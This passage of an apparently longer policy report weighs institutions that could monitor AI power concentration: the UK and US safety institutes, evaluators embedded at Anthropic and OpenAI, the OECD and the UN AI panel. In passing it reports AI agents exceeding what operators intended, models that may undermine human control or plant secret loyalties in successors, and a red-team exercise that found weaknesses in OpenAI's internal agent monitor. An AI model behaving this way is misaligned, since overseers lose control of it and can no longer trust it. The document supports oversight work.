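AISI's mandate could change. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Narayan has called frontier AI a question of "democratic power" as well as national security. But ministers would have to agree to add such a question to AISI's work, and *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government struggling to decide which risks its rules should address.

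### Reporting on one's own government

An institute inside a government cannot easily report that its own government is gaining too much power through AI. Ministers choose the institute's leaders and pay its staff, and security agencies control much of the evidence. The institute's leaders could also leave the subject off the research plan without anyone ordering them to.

The American center shows how little protection an institute may have. ABC News reports that in April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since run the center as acting director. In November two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could shape its findings, while others argue that being closer to the president could bring it more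 influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

By August the center had also stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why. It still publishes other material. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments in late November on draft guidance for measuring how much AI improves people's ability to do a task. But guidance on testing models doesn't show how safely they perform. For a monitor, a record that stops without explanation would be worse than one that was always incomplete, because readers could not tell whether the missing findings were alarming.

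Britain's experience is more encouraging. On November 29, 2026, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though they were highly uncertain about this. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations". Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day and had AISI publish it. The institute has also been open about its own failures. In a statement to Parliament, Narayan included AISI among the organizations that had reported AI agents going beyond what their operators intended.

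Still, the letter was mainly about AI companies, and it supported Burnham's plan to put AI safety at the top of the G20 agenda. It also reached the public through the prime minister, who chose when to release it. A letter about ministers using AI to avoid scrutiny would have gone to the prime minister too. The AI Security Institute has other close ties to the government. It says that its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and it was one of the bodies that issued the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

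Relying on developers for models creates a similar problem, since a developer can withhold its next model after a damaging report. Developers have reasons to keep cooperating, because government testers find flaws for them and a good result reassures customers. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the American center more money and support. But a company is likely to value a tester that finds security flaws more than one that reports how much power the company has. Staff move between institutes and developers, and AISI has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These hires bring knowledge that governments lack, but staff who expect to return to a developer may hesitate to embarrass it.

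### Three possible remedies

A law could give an institute the right to see models, a fixed term for its head and a duty to publish. ControlAI, a British campaign group, wants AISI to become an independent regulator and says the government has already promised to give AISI a statutory basis. A legal right of access would largely end an institute's dependence on developers' goodwill. Developers might respond by sharing only what the law requires, so the law would have to cover internal models and training data explicitly.

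A statute would do less to check the government's own power. ControlAI's proposed regulator would still belong to a ministry, and the EU AI Office remains part of the Commission despite its legal powers. The Commission has no army and few police powers, so it has less conduct of its own to hide than a national government does. But the law that gives the office its powers over companies also bars it from overseeing member states' armed forces. In the United States, *Trump v. Slaughter* makes it doubtful that Congress could give an institute both compulsory powers and a head whom the president cannot dismiss.

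A second remedy is to have the institute report to the legislature. Its head could send findings to a committee and to ministers on the same day, so that no minister could delay them. Parliamentary committees have shown some willingness to criticize the government. The UK business committee found ten gaps in the government's approach, even though seven of its 11 members belong to the governing party. In a September 2026 letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the chair of the science committee, Chi Onwurah, asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough and promised to publish their reply. She questioned how the head of a public research funder could also take a lobbying role at Anthropic.

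Committees can ask such questions only about what they know, and the most important evidence on military AI would be secret. Questions from Congress had not led the American center to resume its reports by early November. A reporting line would therefore work best if the institute also had to publish a list of the subjects it could not examine and who stopped it. If a legislature loyal to the government did nothing, it would then be ignoring a published record.

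Foreign institutes could also review one another's work. They could build on the joint tests and on agreements to share research findings, such as the one the AI Security Institute made with its Australian counterpart in May 2026. If several institutes tested the same model for hidden loyalties, one government could not easily suppress the result. Reviewers could also check whether an institute had examined its own country's companies as closely as foreign ones.

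The review would be weakest on state power. No government is likely to let foreigners inspect its military systems, and close allies have reasons not to embarrass each other. Britain, for example, would risk its access to American models and intelligence if AISI criticized how the US government used AI. A government that was using AI to escape oversight by its own courts and parliament could leave the network. The other members would then lose their access, but the departure would be public.

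## Private evaluators inside AI companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises. These evaluators can see how a company trains and uses unreleased models, which would be valuable evidence for a monitor of AI power concentration. But they work there at the companies' invitation, which the companies can withdraw.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for external evaluators working inside AI companies. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the company's staff may have been using the model for months, so any harm it could do inside the company might already have happened. Much of the risk also depends on the company's safeguards and procedures, which a test of the model cannot cover.

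### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give evaluators much the same access as employees. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has started with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, but both have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. In *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports that six METR staff can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team.

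METR previously had to rely much more on what Anthropic chose to tell it. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1, its main evidence was benchmark scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire and one interview. It had ten working days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei's promise with a similar one. In November the company signed agreements with four assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the projects. Both concern alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers intend.

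| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Safety risks and whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments | Whether models try to undermine human control of themselves or their successors | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behavior |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk team, with company hardware and office space | Training, testing and internal use, within agreed limits | OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
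| Control over publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay | The same |
| Duration | Ongoing, but Anthropic can withdraw access | Four months | Six weeks |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the program appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them. OpenAI says the pilots meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Apollo Research also obtained the right to explain publicly the limits it worked under, so readers should be able to see how much the agreed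 scope left out.

METR accepts no cash from AI companies, but it does accept free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. It could therefore survive if any one company stopped cooperating, but it would lose the access its reports depend on.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

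METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed report to come from this kind of access so far. It examines whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, so most of the work came before Anthropic announced METR's new access.

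Anthropic gave METR data on training methods, compute and headcount, benchmark scores for internal models, its own estimates of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. But METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared two rates of improvement:

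acceleration = (points gained per month since October 2025) ÷ (points gained per month from March 2024 to October 2025)

This came to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it previously would have made in two. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

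The result depends heavily on how METR analyzed the data. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. If so, and if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at only about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement, though researchers saw signs that this might change soon.

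Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, details of possible bottlenecks and some forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

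METR kept the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is a good model for any monitor that handles secrets, because readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. They still cannot judge whether METR read that evidence correctly, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Ajeya Cotra of METR had warned about this problem about six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), arguing that the science of losing control of AI is too young for the public to rely on experts' private judgments.

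Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since publishing its methods could speed up a race many people already think is too fast. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider cannot tell which consideration mattered more. They are a serious loss for a monitor of power concentration, because the information most useful to a competitor would often be the best evidence of how large the company's lead is.

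Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the subject. It could report that the check had been dropped, but it could not require Anthropic to carry it out.

### Why the pace inside a company matters

Faster internal progress can widen the gap between a company and everyone else even if the company's release policy stays the same. Suppose a company always uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it. If the pace of progress doubles, that delay puts its staff six months ahead of the public instead of three, measured at the old pace. METR's plausible range for the speedup, 1.3 to 3 times, would make the lead about four to nine months.

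A monitor without access to Anthropic's internal models could have missed the acceleration in AI progress until those models were released. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument fails once the internal models are included.

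A company with better AI for research can also build its next model sooner, which could increase its lead over competitors. METR's report does not establish that this is happening. Other developers may be speeding up by a similar amount, in which case no company would gain on the others, but all of them would move further ahead of governments, universities and the public. Benchmark scores on well-specified tasks are also a weak guide to how much economic or political power a company has gained. The assessment is best read as an early warning, which a monitor would need to follow up with evidence about revenue, customers and government contracts.

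### What Anthropic told the public

Inside access also let METR compare what Anthropic published with what it wrote privately. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two.

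In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

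METR had disagreed with Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because the report relied on a survey with a poor sample and poorly framed questions. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

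These reports name the company and contradict it on specific points, which statistical agencies and competition authorities often cannot do. They are the best evidence that private evaluators can help a monitor.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei cited banking as a precedent, because regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's own staff. The daily work may well be similar, but bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. US law lets them look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and the bank cannot send them away. The examiners' agency can order the bank to stop unsafe practices, fine it and remove its executives. METR can ask Anthropic for information and publish what it learns, but it cannot compel an answer, and Anthropic can end its access.

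In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) calls the comparison badly misleading and doubts that METR is independent at all. METR had about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that free tokens are a form of payment, and traces some of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. During the assessment, Anthropic offered a job to a member of METR's team, which created a further conflict of interest. That person declined, and METR had a colleague without the conflict review the work.

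Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its reports on Anthropic's acceleration and on Anthropic's August risk report. METR contradicted the company in those reports despite the ties, but the reports cannot show what METR might have left out. METR says its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Legal authority has its own limits. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review of the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank found that supervisors had identified problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Examiners' reports are also normally confidential, whereas METR has the right to publish. A monitor needs that right as well as an examiner's right to enter and ask questions, but it does not need the power to remove executives.

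### Consent, scope and government

A company with something to hide can decline to host evaluators. Public pressure may help, since Altman made his promise after Amodei made his, but the OpenAI pilots show that a company can scale back its promise substantially before evaluators arrive. Evaluators also become targets for people who want the companies' secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they did not reach sensitive information.

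The current projects are about safety, so they would not normally cover investors' rights, cloud contracts or who gets access to the strongest models. Apollo Research's project comes closest to covering the official route to concentrated power. It looks for models that try to undermine the alignment of their successors, and a model designed to pass on a secret loyalty would behave similarly. But as with voluntary government testing, an executive who had planted a secret loyalty could withhold the relevant training data from the evaluators.

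Evaluators inside AI companies can see almost nothing of what governments do with AI. They might learn that an army had bought a model, but the army decides which tasks to give it and whose orders it follows. The company may not know these things either if the model runs on a classified network. A government could also insist that evaluators stay away from its contracts, and a company that depended on those contracts would probably comply.

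Legislatures could make evaluators somewhat less dependent on companies' consent by requiring the largest developers to admit evaluators chosen by someone else. They could also let those evaluators pass redacted evidence to a public body with suitable security. Mowshowitz supports a quicker option, the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena might produce the evidence missing from METR's assessment, but only once, and a monitor would need the same information every few months.

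Until such a law exists, a monitor could ask private evaluators to include a few standard questions in their agreements about how fast internal models are improving, how long the company uses them before release, and how much compute it devotes to its own research. Companies that would refuse to give exact figures might agree to give ranges.

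## The OECD and its AI Policy Observatory

The OECD collects information from dozens of countries and arranges it so that readers can compare them, which a monitor of AI power concentration would also have to do. This information is shallower than what private evaluators learn about the one or two companies they study. The OECD already runs an AI observatory, and it helped write the standard handbook on composite indicators. But its 38 member governments control its budget, approve many of its reports and supply some of its data, and the richest member, the United States, hosts most of the world's AI compute.

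### From principles to an observatory

In May 2019 the member governments adopted the OECD AI Principles, which the OECD calls the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The principles are not legally binding, so their effect depends on what governments do with them. In 2020 the OECD opened the AI Policy Observatory to give policymakers data on how countries were applying them.

The Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that also started in 2020, merged its work with the OECD's in July 2024. The combined partnership has let the OECD work on AI with non-member countries such as India, Brazil and Singapore. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the partnership to 46 countries, which do not include China.

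### Who supplies the data

| Product | Who supplies the data | What the OECD does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy Navigator | Governments' contact points and OECD analysts | Publishes and updates the entries |
| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | News outlets, through a commercial aggregator | Sorts the reports with AI models, without verifying them |
| Public cloud compute measure | Cloud companies' own websites | Counts the locations that offer AI chips |
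| Hiroshima reports | The companies and other organizations that take part | Publishes them in full, without reviewing them |

The Policy Navigator is a database of more than 1,300 policies and programs from over 80 jurisdictions and international organizations. The OECD's *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025) explains that OECD analysts and national contact points both submit entries. Officials know their own country's programs and everyone fills in the same categories, which makes the database useful for comparing policies. It is less useful for scrutinizing them, because a government can describe a program flatteringly or leave it out. Analysts do look at what governments send, and one updated an entry on the UN's scientific panel on AI four days after a contact point added it on May 13, 2026. But editing an entry is not the same as checking whether the program exists on the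 scale claimed, and the OECD plans to let contact points contribute more directly.

The incident monitor relies on press reports rather than on governments. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the aggregator Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small OpenAI model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly cause it. The models then classify each article, and the event gets the label given to the majority of its articles. About 1,000 AI-related events enter the system each day. The methodology puts the number identified as incidents or hazards at around 10 in one place and an average of 30 in another.

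For tracking power concentration, the definition of harm is a bigger problem than how incidents are counted. The definition covers injury, disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. It would include unlawful surveillance but not a company quietly gaining control of its main rival's computing supply. Countries that censor their press would also tend to show fewer incidents, so places where political power is most concentrated could look the safest. In addition, OpenAI's models, running on Microsoft's cloud, classify news about OpenAI. Nothing suggests this has biased the results, and the OECD could check by having another developer's model classify a sample.

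The compute measure depends on what cloud companies advertise. Researchers count "cloud regions", places where a provider runs data centers for customers, and record which types of AI chip each offers. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* describes a 2023 pilot that found 187 regions belonging to six providers in 39 economies. Thirteen OECD countries had public cloud compute suitable for training advanced models, four had only enough for running them, and the other 21 had none. The full method covers nine providers that together receive over 70% of world spending on public cloud services.

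The method needs few resources and anyone can repeat it, but it records the types of chip in a region and not their quantities. A region with a few hundred training chips counts the same as one with a few hundred thousand. The method also leaves out clusters that companies keep for their own use. Epoch AI's estimates are less certain but much closer to what a monitor would need, because they cover how much compute each company owns and uses.

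The fourth product began with the G7 group of wealthy democracies, which agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 through the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 later asked the OECD to find a way to monitor who was following the code. Under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, organizations report on the code's 11 actions, such as assessing risks and reporting incidents. The first round, in 2025, brought 25 reports. After the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version in May, more than 50 organizations promised to use it.

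Reporting under the framework is voluntary, and the OECD states that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" what it receives. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and a Korean preparatory school all submitted reports in 2026. As of November 19, the published list did not name Meta, xAI or any Chinese company, though two American entries lacked a name. The French developer Mistral AI had promised a report but was not listed. Although none of the framework's 11 actions concerns how much power a company has, it could still be useful to a monitor because it publishes companies' answers to the same questions in one place, where journalists or evaluators can compare them with other evidence.

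### How member governments approve a report

The OECD's governing Council has one representative from each member. The Council acts by "mutual agreement" under the OECD's founding convention, which nearly always means that no member objects. Below the Council, committees of national officials oversee each subject, and a permanent staff, the Secretariat, does the research and drafting. The Digital Policy Committee approves many of the papers on AI, often by circulating a text and treating silence as consent.

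Peer review is the OECD's main way of judging a member. Its regular surveys of national economies show how it works:

1. The Secretariat sends the country a questionnaire, and the answers provide much of the early evidence.
2. Staff visit to interview officials, and usually some people outside government.
3. The Secretariat writes a draft and sends it to the country for comment.
4. A committee of all the members discusses the draft. Two other countries lead the questioning, and the reviewed country's officials defend their record.
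5. The Secretariat and the country's delegation work through the changes, and the committee approves the final text.

The reviewed government can therefore shape the evidence at the first stage, dispute facts at the third, challenge the conclusions at the fourth and negotiate the wording at the fifth. Much of this improves the report, because officials catch mistakes and are more likely to act on advice they helped refine. But readers never see what was removed. Publishing the first draft alongside the final one would be a simple safeguard for a monitor, though governments would probably resist it.

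Some subjects may not reach the drafting stage. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, writes that under Angel Gurría, who led the OECD from 2006 to 2021, people proposing hard-hitting research sometimes struggled to get support from the leadership. The Secretariat has more freedom with working papers, which it can publish with a notice that they do not represent members' official views. It could say more about AI power in a working paper than in a peer review, but a government could dismiss the working paper more easily.

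### Who pays

Every member has to contribute to the core budget, known as Part I. One portion of the bill is the same for everyone and the rest depends on the size of each economy. Part II pays for programs that only some members want. The OECD put Part I at €229.9 million in 2024 and Part II at €122.1 million. The largest shares of Part I in 2023 were:

| Member | Share of Part I |
|---|---|
| United States | 18.3% |
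| Japan | 8.5% |
| Germany | 7.6% |
| United Kingdom | 5.5% |
| France | 5.1% |

At that share, the United States would have owed about €42 million toward the 2024 core budget. If it left, the other 37 members would have to pay about 22% more to keep Part I the same size. That would strain the OECD but not end it, and the organization already depends less on US money than it did in 2016, when the US share was nearly 21%.

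Governments can also make voluntary contributions for particular work. Germany supports a program on AI and employment, and a private charity, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, supports the incident monitor. Voluntary money lets the OECD start projects quickly, but a donor that dislikes the results can decline to renew without persuading the other members. The OECD's Council approves the whole budget every two years. A monitor would be safer in Part I of the budget, where a single government would find it harder to withdraw the money, but all the members would have to agree to include it.

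In 2026 the United States has put pressure on the OECD while remaining a member. In January nearly 150 countries agreed to exempt large American multinationals from the 15% global minimum tax that the OECD had brokered in 2021, after the Trump administration negotiated the change with the rest of the G7 (Fortune, 2026). The U.S. Treasury called this a victory for American sovereignty in *Treasury Secures Agreement to Exempt U.S.-Headquartered Companies from Biden Global Tax Plan*. The OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, also praised the deal as a landmark in tax cooperation. Two days later the president ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies. The White House's *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) did not list the OECD but stated that the review was continuing.

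Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Pulls Out of 66 International Bureaucracies, Which is a Positive Development*, complained that the United States had not also left the OECD, even though it promotes higher taxes. In October Kim Ruhl, a former delegate to the OECD, wrote that some US policymakers wanted to cut or end its funding. Ruhl's article in El Financiero, *Hay que recuperar la OCDE, no abandonarla*, argues for staying and using American influence to turn the organization back toward economics, especially competition with China. An OECD monitor that reported on American AI companies would give the critics a new grievance, while one that reported mainly on China might please them but would lose credibility everywhere else.

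### The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

The World Bank's Doing Business report shows what can happen when an international organization ranks the governments that own it. From the early 2000s, the Bank scored countries on how easy their rules made it to run a company. By the end, the report covered 190 economies and relied mostly on questionnaires answered by local lawyers, accountants and other specialists. Governments advertised their rankings and set targets for improving them.

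In June 2020 staff reported irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions, and the bank suspended the ranking that August. An internal review that December corrected the figures for four countries:

| Country | Edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | 62 | 63 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | 16 | 16 |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | 34 | 28 |

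Azerbaijan had ranked lower than it should have. The changes to China's scores for starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes returned it to the same position it had held the year before.

The bank's board then hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reported in September 2021. It found that aides to the bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had pressed the Doing Business team to look for changes to the method that would raise China's score, including adding data from Hong Kong. WilmerHale presumed the aides were acting at Kim's direction. It also found that Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, and an adviser had pressed for changes to specific figures. At the time, the bank was asking its shareholders for more capital and expected China to play a key part. WilmerHale concluded that the changes for Saudi Arabia, which paid the bank for advice, were probably meant to reward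 the country.

Georgieva, who by then led the IMF, rejected the findings about her role and denied pressing staff to manipulate data. Shanta Devarajan, who had overseen the Doing Business team, said she had never pressured him to change the figures and had wanted to be sure they were right. The IMF's board reviewed the evidence in October 2021, decided that it did not conclusively show improper conduct, and kept Georgieva in the post. Who ordered what remains in dispute, but the bank itself had corrected the data.

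The World Bank ended Doing Business on the day it released WilmerHale's report, saying that trust in its research was vital. Outside economists had also found serious faults in the method. The successor, Business Ready, scores each subject separately and has no overall ranking, so there is less to gain from making small changes to a few figures.

The OECD does not lend money or raise capital from China, so it lacks the motive WilmerHale described, but it does negotiate its budget with the governments it assesses. China's false rank had been public for more than two and a half years before the internal complaint, because outsiders could not see the changes being made. If a monitor locked its data before calculating any scores and published every later correction, a senior official could not improve a country's position unnoticed.

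### PISA and the anti-bribery reviews

The OECD has also published results that embarrassed its members. Its PISA tests compare the reading, mathematics and science skills of 15-year-olds. In the first round, published in 2001, Germany scored below average in all three subjects. Germans called this the "PISA shock", and the country reformed its schools but stayed in the OECD. Such results survive partly because they come from tests that students sit under common rules, rather than from what ministers report. The OECD can also reject data that look wrong, as it did when it initially withheld Spain's reading results from the 2018 round.

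Governments decide whether to take part in PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-old students. India skipped the following rounds after two of its states scored near the bottom in 2009. China entered only four of its richest provinces and cities in 2018, and they came first. A monitor that let governments choose which agencies or companies it examined would get similarly selective results.

The anti-bribery reviews are a better model for judging how a state behaves. Countries that joined the OECD's 1997 convention against bribing foreign officials agreed to examine one another's laws and prosecutions. The reviewed country can comment on the report and record its disagreement, but under a rule known as "consensus minus one" it cannot block the report's adoption. The participating countries then publish the report.

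Britain tested the system in December 2006, when it dropped an investigation into BAE Systems' arms sales to Saudi Arabia, citing national security. The reviewers said publicly that they had serious concerns, and in 2008 they sharply criticized Britain for failing to modernize its bribery law. Parliament passed a much stricter law in 2010, probably in part because of the reviews. But the reviews did not revive the investigation, nor did they stop President Trump from pausing enforcement of the American law against foreign bribery in February 2025. Consensus minus one protects the publication of a finding, which is most of what a monitor needs, but it cannot make a government act on that finding.

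### What the OECD could publish about its richest members

The OECD could do quite a lot to monitor commercial power. It has already written about concentration in AI markets, and its statisticians could combine members' data on suppliers, cloud spending and compute into comparable tables. The United States might dislike a table showing how heavily other members depend on American companies, but it would have trouble calling the table unfair if the figures came from national statistical agencies. Smaller members would have a reason to want it published.

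The OECD seems very unlikely to report that an American president, or the leader of any other large member, was using AI to escape the control of courts and the legislature. Under ordinary peer review, that government's officials would bargain over the text. A rule of consensus minus one would remove that government's veto, but all the members would first have to agree to the rule. They would be most likely to agree before anyone knew which country the first critical report would concern. Even with that rule, reviewers would need evidence about military and intelligence systems, which the anti-bribery group has never had to obtain. A government could also repeat Britain's appeal to national security at the outset.

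China is not a member of the OECD, so an OECD monitor's coverage would be incomplete. The OECD treats China as one of its "key partners", an arrangement for working with large economies outside the membership that Patrick considers a smart way to stay relevant. But a partner has no duty to undergo a review, so the monitor would have to study Chinese companies and security agencies from public sources. It could at least publish without China's approval, whereas at the World Bank China was a shareholder whose support the management wanted. The Chinese government could reply that a club of its rivals had written the report, and many countries outside the club would agree if the OECD had taken Ruhl's advice and organized its work around competition with China.

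## The UN scientific panel on AI

The UN's AI panel has 40 experts, including two from China and two from the United States, and no government has to approve what they write. These are advantages over the OECD, which does not have China as a member and whose member governments approve many of its reports. The panel's experts have already warned that concentrated AI could lead to "authoritarian capture". But the panel may not study military AI, it relies on other people's research, and it needed donors to produce its first report.

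### How the Panel works

UN members agreed to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in the Global Digital Compact, a technology agreement adopted in September 2024. The UN General Assembly set the Panel's terms in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution it passed without a vote on August 26. Each year the Panel must summarize the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It can also publish shorter thematic briefs whenever it considers them necessary.

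Members serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two can share a nationality or affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The UN secretary-general recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly voted on the list in February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 votes to 2. Paraguay and the United States, which had asked for the vote, voted against the list, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the Panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, who it said helped manage a large state-owned bank.

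Governments voted on the list of members as a whole, so no government could remove an individual critic, and Ukraine could not block one member over a possible conflict of interest. Every term ends on February 11, 2029, so a hostile majority could replace all 40 members at once. Staggered terms would make that harder. The resolution does not rule out second terms, so members who want one have a reason not to offend the people who draw up the next list.

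Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, point out that no member's declaration accompanied the panel's report. They contrast this with the European Medicines Agency, which has a public database of its experts' interests. Tony Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names one of them, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind. These members know things about frontier AI that outsiders don't, but they should probably not help write findings about their employers' power, and the resolution does not require them to step aside.

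The Panel has more control over its text than most UN bodies do. Members promise not to take instructions from any government, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. Three drafting staff from the United Nations University answer to the Panel on content. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the rest of the secretariat, including fundraising. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that governments had not wanted to give that office the job. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the office and the Panel's scientific work because the office has its own policy mandate.

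### Military AI, existing research and policy advice

Negotiators tightened the ban on military subjects while drafting the resolution. A June 2025 draft for the UN General Assembly limited only the resolution itself to non-military AI. A July draft extended the limit to the Panel's own activities, and the final text kept that change. The limit is in the preamble, which normally gives a resolution's background and not its instructions, but the Panel treats it as binding. The Panel also leaves out the misuse of chemical and biological technology where that concerns the military.

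The Panel's remit still covers police, courts, ministries and civilian surveillance. It could therefore ask whether AI is replacing officials who might refuse an unlawful order, but not whether AI is replacing soldiers who might. Forethought's coup scenarios depend heavily on AI replacing soldiers.

The Panel must also work from existing research. It cannot make a company hand over a contract or a government reveal what it has bought. On power concentration, it would have to combine Epoch AI's estimates of who owns chips, the FTC's study of partnerships and METR's work inside Anthropic. This would be useful, since no official body has done it, but any gaps in the original research would remain. If Epoch AI stopped publishing, the Panel could not replace its figures.

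The resolution's requirement that the Panel be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" is much less of an obstacle. A monitor has to report who is gaining power, but it can leave remedies to others. The Panel has also interpreted this rule loosely. Its first report calls for legal incentives to make companies build safer systems and suggests the UN could host talks between developers and governments.

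### The preliminary report

The Panel first met in March 2026 and released its report on July 1, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* covers several of the subjects that a monitor would track:

| Subject | What the Panel reported | What a monitor would still need |
|---|---|---|
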